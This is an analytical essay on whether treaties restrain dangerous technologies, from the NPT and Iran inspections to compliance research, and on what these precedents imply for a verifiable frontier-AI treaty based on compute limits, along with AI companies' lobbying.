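In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where the enriched uranium was, or confirm that Iran had not diverted it. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but none of the sites damaged in 2025. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the 2025 attacks began, and still did not know its exact location. The board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

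Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also worried that others might misuse what the inspectors learned. Saddam Hussein and Vladimir Putin made similar objections. Iran's past secrecy makes it reasonable to suspect that its objections are an excuse, but after two rounds of bombing the military danger is real. Russia and China joined Iran in saying that full inspections depend on an end to attacks and threats, while the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no country can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

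Russia and China can veto any punishment by the Security Council, and Baruch had wanted to prevent such vetoes. But as his critics predicted, the veto did not stop other states from using force. The bombing damaged Iran's plants and also made the inspectors lose track of Iran's most dangerous material.

Iran's parliament has drafted bills to withdraw from the NPT and could pass them quickly once the state decides to leave, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. In late November 2026, the foreign ministry said that it had received no such decision and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty (Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

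The dispute has also divided the treaty's other members. Their review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran. The draft document had already lost its expressions of concern about North Korea.

### Why only nine countries have the bomb

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the original five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy's fear of 15 or 20 by 1975 is a poor baseline for judging what the NPT achieved. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time and describing what might happen if governments did nothing. Most of the treaty's roughly 190 members never tried to build a bomb, and many could not have afforded one.

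Some countries that could have built bombs relied on American protection instead. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American troops on their territory. South Korea began a secret weapons programme after the United States withdrew about 20,000 of those troops in 1971. It ratified the NPT in 1975 and gave up the programme when the United States threatened to reconsider the alliance and block financing for its reactors. Taiwan ratified the treaty in 1970 but still pursued a weapons programme, which it also gave up under American pressure.

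Other countries gave up nuclear weapons or plans for them because their circumstances changed. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending. Argentina and Brazil set up mutual inspections that year and joined the treaty only later.

Treaty membership goes with restraint partly because some states that wanted the bomb, including India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this and still found that ratifying the treaty made a state less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. A statistical correction cannot fully account for a government's private intentions, but there are good reasons to expect the treaty to have some effect. A country has less need for a bomb if inspectors can show that its neighbour isn't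 building one. The treaty also gave the United States a promise it could hold South Korea and Taiwan to, and inspectors who could help check that they kept it. American protection probably mattered more in both places, because each government had pursued weapons when it doubted that protection, and Taiwan had done so while a member of the treaty.

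## How much of the restraint did treaties cause?

Some other treaties, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also attract states that already meant to do what the treaty requires. Comparing members with non-members then exaggerates the treaty's effect, an error called selection bias. Governments also choose what a treaty demands, so high compliance may only mean that they promised little.

### Why states might keep their promises

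Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states generally tend to comply with treaties and that most breaches are not deliberate. Governments lack the resources to keep weighing the pros and cons of every treaty, so officials usually follow the rule until circumstances clearly change. An official who proposes breaking it has to persuade a bureaucracy that works by following rules. The agencies that must comply with a treaty have often helped to shape it. For example, nine other federal bodies cleared the State Department's position on the 1985 ozone convention. Governments also feel some obligation to obey the law, and they would be unlikely to spend years drafting treaties if they expected nobody to keep them.

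Chayes and Chayes attribute many apparent breaches to unclear wording. In the 1972 missile agreement, the United States promised not to use deliberate concealment against Soviet satellites. It then put opaque shelters over missile silos while working on the silos, and the two countries settled whether this was allowed only in their next agreement.

Other breaches happen because a government cannot do what it promised. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 per cent it has to change how power companies and drivers behave, which takes laws, inspectors, money and often years of work. Scholars who share this view think technical help, funding and better ways of settling disputes improve compliance more than punishment does. The payments that closed Russia's CFC plants fit their advice.

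These explanations do not fit every treaty. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear wording and gave its members enough time, and members with more capable governments complied no better than the rest. Chayes and Chayes also concede that nobody can verify their assumption that states tend to comply. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn this record into a compliance rate.

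### An easy treaty and a hard one

Even an accurate compliance rate can mislead. Suppose 100 states emit a pollutant. Without a treaty, 95 of them would emit 100 tonnes a year each and the other five would emit 120 each, for a total of 10,100 tonnes. An easy treaty limits each state to 110 tonnes, and no state changes its emissions. A hard treaty limits each state to 50 tonnes. Sixty states meet that limit, and the other forty miss it but cut their emissions to 80 tonnes each.

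| | Easy treaty | Hard treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per state | 110 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| States that comply | 95% | 60% |
| Total emissions without the treaty | 10,100 tonnes | 10,100 tonnes |
| Total emissions with the treaty | 10,100 tonnes | 6,200 tonnes |
| Effect | None | 39% less pollution |

For a real treaty, analysts can count the states that comply, but they have to estimate how many would have acted the same way without it. Chayes and Chayes knew that compliance and effect can differ, and cited the whaling quotas as an example. They wrote before the Soviet whaling fraud became public.

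*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, answers the optimists with a hypothetical case. A school board member wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She counts mistakes at concerts and finds that orchestras in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, play as accurately as those in a district that has cut nothing. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

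Governments can likewise achieve high compliance without penalties by agreeing only to treaties that are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done, which they call its "depth of cooperation".

A model of a tariff agreement illustrates why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent on each other's goods and agree to lower them. If one cheats by raising its tariff again, the other suspends the agreement for a time. The deeper the agreed cut, the more a country can gain by cheating, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to protect a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

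The history of trade rules fits this prediction. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed most world trade from 1948, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it. But the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked new judges, so a losing country can now often stall a ruling by appealing.

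Downs and colleagues also doubt that most breaches are innocent. They argue that violations of the GATT, such as farm subsidies and import quotas, happened mainly because domestic industries demanded protection. In their view, political leaders prefer penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still give in to an industry when its support is most valuable.

Chayes and Chayes's evidence from the Washington Naval Treaty is less convincing. The American aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons, but the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed that much extra weight for protection against aircraft and submarines. That is the kind of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes describe. Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, another of their examples, only after the limits had lapsed.

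The ozone treaty's effect is harder to judge. Downs and colleagues cite economists who concluded that it mostly recorded cuts countries were already willing to make, and point out that most of the early fall in CFC emissions came before ratification. But *Before Ratification* argues that a treaty can change policy before anyone ratifies it, because a state that expects to benefit may adopt the required policies early to make other states more likely to ratify. The ozone treaty's effect is easier to see in China and India, which joined only after richer members had agreed to pay.

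Downs and colleagues have the better argument about what high compliance proves, but they do not show that help and negotiation are useless. They also concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation and compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

### What 82 studies found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the effects of treaties in general. Steven Hoffman had also led the tobacco study that found no significant change in cigarette consumption. His team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically.

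The team could combine only 82 of these studies, covering 53 treaties. The review describes the 82 as higher-quality, but in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier describes them as the ones that reported their results in enough detail to combine, which is a lower standard.

The studies measured outcomes as different as trade and child labour, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic. A Z-statistic is usually the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty appears to cut emissions by 10 tonnes and the standard error is 5 tonnes, Z is 2. Because Z has no units, researchers can average results originally measured in tonnes, dollars or deaths.

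But a Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A study with a lot of data could find a 1 per cent improvement with a Z of 5, while a study of a few countries could find a 20 per cent improvement with a Z of 1. Trade economists have figures for thousands of pairs of countries over many years, so having more data may account for part of the contrast between trade treaties and the rest.

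Researchers found consistent evidence of the effects governments intended only in trade and finance treaties. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. If so, the convention may have attracted governments whose records were worsening anyway.

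Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice that appeared to make treaties more effective; complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules did not. Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal penalties, perhaps because a country that loses access to a market can close its own in return.

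The enforcement finding supports Downs and colleagues, but selection could distort it too. Governments may accept penalties only for promises they already intend to keep, which would make penalties look more useful than they are. Or they may reserve penalties for the most demanding treaties, which would have the opposite effect.

The review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the main Soviet-American arms agreements. It also depends on which treaties researchers have studied statistically. Statistical study is difficult when almost every country has joined, because few non-members remain for comparison, and when the forbidden act is rare, as germ warfare is. The team's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, focused on health, which may have influenced which studies they found.

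Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied". The 2022 review's title is therefore stronger than its evidence. An average across 53 treaties also cannot show whether any particular one worked.

The effects were also largest in studies that measured from a treaty's signing, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force. Poirier thinks that the publicity and contacts between officials during negotiations may have more effect than the legal obligation. The same pattern could arise if governments adopt policies before ratifying, or if they sign treaties because they are already changing their policies.

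### Restraint without a treaty

People have also held back from some technologies without a binding treaty. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas surveyed technologies that states and scientists delayed or abandoned. The research group AI Impacts has collected cases of "resisted technological temptations", in which people didn't pursue a technology despite strong incentives to do so. Such cases weaken the claim that only a treaty can restrain a technology. But giving up an unprofitable technology takes little restraint, so it matters why people held back.

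In the 1960s, the United States, the Soviet Union, and a British-French partnership set out to build supersonic airliners. The US Senate voted to end funding for Boeing's version in March 1971, after a campaign over its cost, noise and possible damage to the ozone layer. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of sonic booms. Only the British and French national airlines bought Concorde, the aircraft their countries built, which entered service in 1976 and retired in 2003.

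National noise rules barred Concorde from flying at supersonic speed over land, which reduced its market. But it could legally fly at full speed across the Atlantic, and other airlines still did not want it. It carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, and governments had to absorb its development costs. Cost and weak demand explain more of the restraint than law does. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the overland ban, and American companies are developing quieter designs. If airlines buy them in large numbers, the ban will have mattered more than Concorde's record suggests.

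Cost explains much less of the restraint on heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. The main editing tool, CRISPR, is cheap. Demand has been limited, partly because the technique is not yet safe and partly because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. Law is also a barrier. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it.

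The Council of Europe's 1997 bioethics convention cannot account for most of the restraint on heritable genome editing. It forbids the practice but binds only about 30 European states. Britain, Germany, China and the United States have not joined the convention, yet they also restrict heritable editing. Germany banned it in 1990, seven years before the convention.

Professional norms did not prevent the first attempt to create gene-edited babies. The organisers of an international scientific summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to proceed, but in November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other scientist announced an edited baby in the next five years, which is some evidence that the punishment deterred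 people whom disapproval alone might not have stopped.

A pause in genetic engineering in the 1970s is better evidence for professional norms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists were eager to do the experiments, could afford them and faced no law against them, yet they appear to have observed the pause until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. However, the pause lasted only seven months, and no industry yet depended on the technique.

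### Where a treaty's own effect is visible

Selection, the tendency of states to join treaties they would comply with anyway, is enough to explain compliance when members gave up nothing, as with Russia's target under the Kyoto Protocol. It cannot explain why tanker owners obeyed MARPOL's equipment rules much better than its discharge limits, because the same states had accepted both. Differences in compliance between two rules in the same treaty are therefore among the best evidence that a rule's design matters.

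A state's conduct after it leaves a treaty can also show what the treaty prevented. The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile of the banned range 16 days later. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and began installing interceptors in Alaska in 2004, at a site the treaty would not have allowed. Finland planned to bring mines back after leaving the mine treaty. By contrast, Japan caught fewer whales after it left the whaling convention, so by 2019 the convention was probably no longer limiting its total catch.

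Evidence from withdrawals has its own selection problem, since governments tend to leave a treaty when they most want what it forbids. The American missile test is good evidence that the INF Treaty was restraining the United States in 2019, but much weaker evidence that it did so in the 1990s, when the United States had less use for such missiles.

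## Which precedents fit AI, and which do not

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, partly resembles each of the earlier technologies. The table compares it with three of them on features that helped or hindered a treaty.

| Feature | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Yes, at a higher price | An ally's protection, for some states | Other weapons, for strong states | Partial |
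| Producers | A few large companies | Nine states | Potentially many laboratories | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
| Visibility of production | Moderate | Fairly high | Low | High for large data centres, low for what they are doing |
| Military value | Very low | Very high | Low for strong armies | High, but uncertain |
| Agreement about the harm | Strong by 1988 | Strong since 1945 | Strong | Weak |
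| Speed of change | Slow | Slow | Fast | Very fast |

Narrower AI systems can replace a frontier model in some jobs, such as driving a car. But frontier models are valuable largely because one model can do many jobs, whereas a refrigerator maker replacing CFCs needed only another coolant.

Few companies can train a frontier model, and most of them are American or Chinese. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt the most dangerous AI development. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused development, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the paper estimates that a company elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments could therefore start a treaty, but they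 would soon need other countries to join.

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether their chips are training a new model or running an old one.

Governments expect AI to be useful in war but do not know how useful. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a government has little reason to accept monitoring if it expects a temporary lead in AI to become permanent.

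People also disagree about the harm. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that more than 20 governments, including those of the United States and China, acknowledged risks that year from misuse and from systems that do not act as intended. But the worst harm from AI is still a forecast, whereas scientists had measured the loss of ozone by March 1988.

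AI training methods also change quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, still require enriched uranium or plutonium, as they did in 1945.

### The argument over analogies

The best precedent may depend on how AI develops. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. International controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that could do broad harm, needs large resources and relies on equipment officials can monitor. The looser arrangements that govern the internet may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, Vermeer suggests following the way genetic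 engineering is governed and advises caution about copying the rules for encryption.

A model could move from the first of these groups to the third as training gets cheaper. If the computation needed kept falling by two-thirds a year, it would shrink by a factor of about 240 in five years. Nuclear-style controls might then only delay this move. Genetic engineering offers little reassurance about what would follow, since the 1974 pause lasted seven months and professional disapproval did not stop He Jiankui.

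*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons have a narrow purpose, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also note that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event like Hiroshima has united governments about the danger. The review argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides a vocabulary for rivalry between great powers, offers cautionary examples of plans that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss.

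This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would work. Scher and colleagues concede something similar about their own precedents, which they say show that governments can adopt a measure but not that it would be effective for AI. The review also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They doubt that governments will agree on AI until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

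Wasil and colleagues drew lessons from five arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technically expert staff, benefits for countries that join, and extra influence for the leading AI powers. The IAEA gives countries with advanced nuclear technology this kind of influence by reserving 13 of its 35 board seats for them. But governments did agree to all five arrangements, so these cases cannot explain why governments sometimes fail to reach any agreement.

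The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest of the five to a control on computer chips. Its members agreed in 1996 to coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods, and they update the lists of controlled items by consensus. Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct updates, and the other members cannot expel it, so some have set controls outside the arrangement. A treaty on AI would need much faster revisions. The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is a better model because it lets a large majority tighten a limit for everyone.

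### Two questions about dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, offer a more systematic way to choose a precedent, based on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military use from its civilian use, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how countries develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how many uses the technology has in the armed forces and the economy, and cheap technologies with many uses score high on it.

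When a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, other states need closer monitoring to detect cheating. When the technology is widespread, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe place technologies with both problems in a "dead zone".

They coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 cases.

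| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. The technology put few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States relied on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States could accept intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology. Agreements almost always failed. |

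The only agreement in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Satellites entered the zone around 1970. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

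Long-range missiles, by contrast, became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s its missiles were in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe think this change helped make the 1972 missile agreement possible. Better spy satellites and Soviet parity with the United States are two other possible causes, and we can't separate the effects of the three from a single case.

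The data have other limits. One of the four groups has only two cases and another has only five, and the researchers who proposed the theory also did the coding. They left out technologies that are not weapons in themselves. In an appendix they quickly code semiconductors and high-performance computers, and both would fall in the dead zone. But they excluded such technologies partly because states had little reason to limit them, so the lack of a past treaty on chips is poor evidence that one is impossible.

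Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control military AI to fail, because its purpose would be hidden in software and the same techniques would be used in many weapons and products. Their prediction is more convincing for some kinds of AI than for others.

**Frontier training.** A limit on the size of every training run would apply to armies and companies alike, so inspectors would not have to tell military from civilian training. They would still have to tell a large training run from other work on the same chips. The data centre is easy to see, but it may also serve commercial customers and intelligence agencies. Frontier training is therefore closer to warships and aircraft than to cyber weapons, which suggests monitoring from outside, with tightly restricted inspections.

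**Deployed models** belong in the dead zone because the same model can write software for a bank or for a military hacking unit, and satellites can't detect when it is copied.

**Autonomous weapons.** Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006. A software update may be enough to let a drone choose its own targets. They suggest regulating behaviour when a capability is too hard to control. A treaty could, for instance, require a person to approve each attack. But observers may be unable to tell whether anyone approved an attack, and any penalty would come after the damage.

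### A treaty that counts computation

Most proposals for a verifiable AI treaty focus on compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run AI systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments build a "pause button" that would temporarily stop training above a set amount of computation. The proposal combines a global chip registry and export controls with limits built into the chips, though the paper acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready.

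Scher and colleagues go further and have drafted a treaty that would prohibit superintelligence until researchers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country.

The first step is to register the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s, which are leading AI chips made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chips would go into declared data centres, and governments would update the register every 90 days. Companies could keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onward.

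Inspectors would then monitor what the chips do, at first through regular physical access to the data centres. The draft expresses the hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace much of this work. It cites an estimate of two to five years to develop devices that would work against a capable government.

The limits themselves depend on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

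| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

Companies had already released some models by 2025 that took more computation to train than the upper limit allows. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model.

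A developer planning a training run between the two main thresholds would have to submit its code, data and estimated computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could allow only training methods on an agreed list, because the treaty would also, unusually, restrict research into better methods.

Under the draft, governments could also request short-notice challenge inspections, but a council would have to approve them by consensus. Because the council would initially consist of the United States and China, the wording appears to let either country block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state no such veto.

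If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then disrupt its AI development, and according to the draft, gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable. The attacks on Iran show the risk of such disruption, since they left inspectors unable to locate Iran's most dangerous material.

### Cheaper training and hidden chips

Progress in training methods would steadily weaken a fixed limit on training computation. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

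The draft treaty would restrict the research and lower the thresholds when necessary. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, but keeping the change longer would require the council's agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that officials give new models a broad set of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reaches an earlier level of performance with less computation.

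Research is much harder to monitor than chips. The draft would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to monitor it, and estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet Union employed about as many people in its biological weapons programme and hid the programme's scale for years.

Smaller models are a related problem. According to Scher and colleagues, models trained with about 10²² operations have appeared harmless so far, but better methods could change that. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities without new training, by doing more computation each time it answers a question, which a limit on training would miss. The draft acknowledges that once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would take more invasive monitoring. This is its main argument for acting early.

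A government or company could also spread its chips among many small sites. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast connection or work together on a task, but inspectors would still have to find them. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The times below extend that calculation to larger hidden clusters, assuming the chips work together without extra losses.

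| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²³ operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | The authors' view of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 weeks | 2 years | Very difficult |
| 100 | 12 days | 4 months | Difficult |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | Probably fairly easy |

So a cluster that inspectors might well miss could break the main limit in less than two weeks. That alone would not be a disaster, because the paper leaves a margin by setting the limit below the level it treats as dangerous. But the margin would shrink as methods improved, and a hidden cluster could carry out one run after another.

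Stolen models would let a cheat skip most of the training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that the release of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, has no direct nuclear parallel. A thief can copy weights, unlike plutonium. Companies have already published the weights of many large models, and the draft does not try to recall them. It limits further training to 10²³ operations, but even a cluster of 16 chips, which nobody would have to declare, could reach that in ten weeks. The draft offers more protection against theft of the largest models, because running one for many users takes many chips.

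### What inspectors would learn

Inspectors under the MIRI draft would see a developer's training code and data. They could not take data away, and the site would log what they looked at, but they could remember what they read. In a data centre that also served the armed forces, they might learn how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Governments have repeatedly refused inspections for similar reasons.

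Daley tests a milder agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. Chips could produce records that confirm the size of a run without revealing its contents. But these records might still show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite images and hiring data. AI is making such analysis easier, and governments could become less willing to accept monitoring as it reveals more.

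He expects a cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, opponents cite the remaining doubts to demand more proof, and those demands revive the fear of spying. Something similar happened in the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were based on how much doubt each government would tolerate, not on seismology.

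To address this, Daley proposes that both countries test the monitoring tools together before they negotiate, measuring what other information the tools leak as well as what they detect. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took them two decades. Recent work on AI has measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. That is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the method would work against a hostile government across a whole treaty.

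Daley's agreement would be easier to accept than the MIRI draft because it requires less access and no halt, but it would also achieve less. If the danger is that someone builds superintelligence at all, advance notice helps only if other governments can then prevent it.

### Could safer AI be the substitute?

The MIRI draft would allow less dangerous AI. Companies could keep running existing models, and officials could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even from the 10²⁴ limit. This might be enough for many customers.

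Some companies might profit, as DuPont expected to from its new refrigerants. The draft would protect the owners of the strongest existing models, since no competitor could lawfully train a new one of the same size. But rivals could still offer models whose weights are already public, which would hold prices down. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, whereas a company that mainly builds ever more capable models would be closer to a cigarette maker.

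The substitute would also be harder to define. A chemist can tell an HFC from a CFC by its formula, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained. A large run approved for medical research might produce a model with much broader abilities. Inspectors could test it afterwards, but by then the developer would already have it.

Armed forces could also use specialised AI for many tasks. But for a government that hopes to get ahead of its rivals, or fears falling behind them, a safer product is no substitute for a lead. South Korea and Taiwan had a stronger ally to protect them when they gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. The United States and China have no such ally, so each would have to rely on evidence that the other had stopped.

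## Who supports and who opposes binding AI rules

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI but had not agreed to any binding limits on it. American AI companies disagreed in public about whether they wanted such limits.

### What the companies have at stake

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. It also had $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at its pace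 in early 2026, and it owes this money regardless of how its business does.

A halt to new models would therefore be dangerous for Anthropic. Substantially all of its revenue comes from AI, and more than 80 per cent of it in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If competitors had to stop too, customers might go on paying for the existing models. But the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by 97 per cent since the end of 2024, so those models could bring in less while Anthropic's bills stayed the same.

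Companies spend little on lobbying compared with these sums. Anthropic reported $3.53 million for the first half of 2026 (Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*) and $2.11 million for the third quarter. That is about 17 cents for every $1,000 of revenue. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links the third-quarter rise to criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

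The table lists four companies' lobbying spending in that quarter alongside their positions. The Meta figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and the others come from *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the amounts are only roughly comparable.

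| Company | Lobbying, July–September 2026 | Public position | Conduct that complicates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | No need for an industry-wide slowdown | Delayed a model over safety concerns |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Against tight limits on chip exports | Signed a voluntary safety accord |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | For a slower pace and stricter rules | Weakened its own promise to pause |
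| OpenAI | $1.53 million | For mandatory national rules | Its president funded opponents of strict rules |

The total does not measure opposition to regulation, because lobbying records name the subject a company raised but often not what it asked for. Anthropic's subjects included export controls and children's online safety. OpenAI listed cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that exchange information with competitors.

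NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the spending of two political funding networks in the November 2026 congressional elections. Public First, which favours stricter rules and received money from Anthropic, said it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. It aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them, according to Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*.

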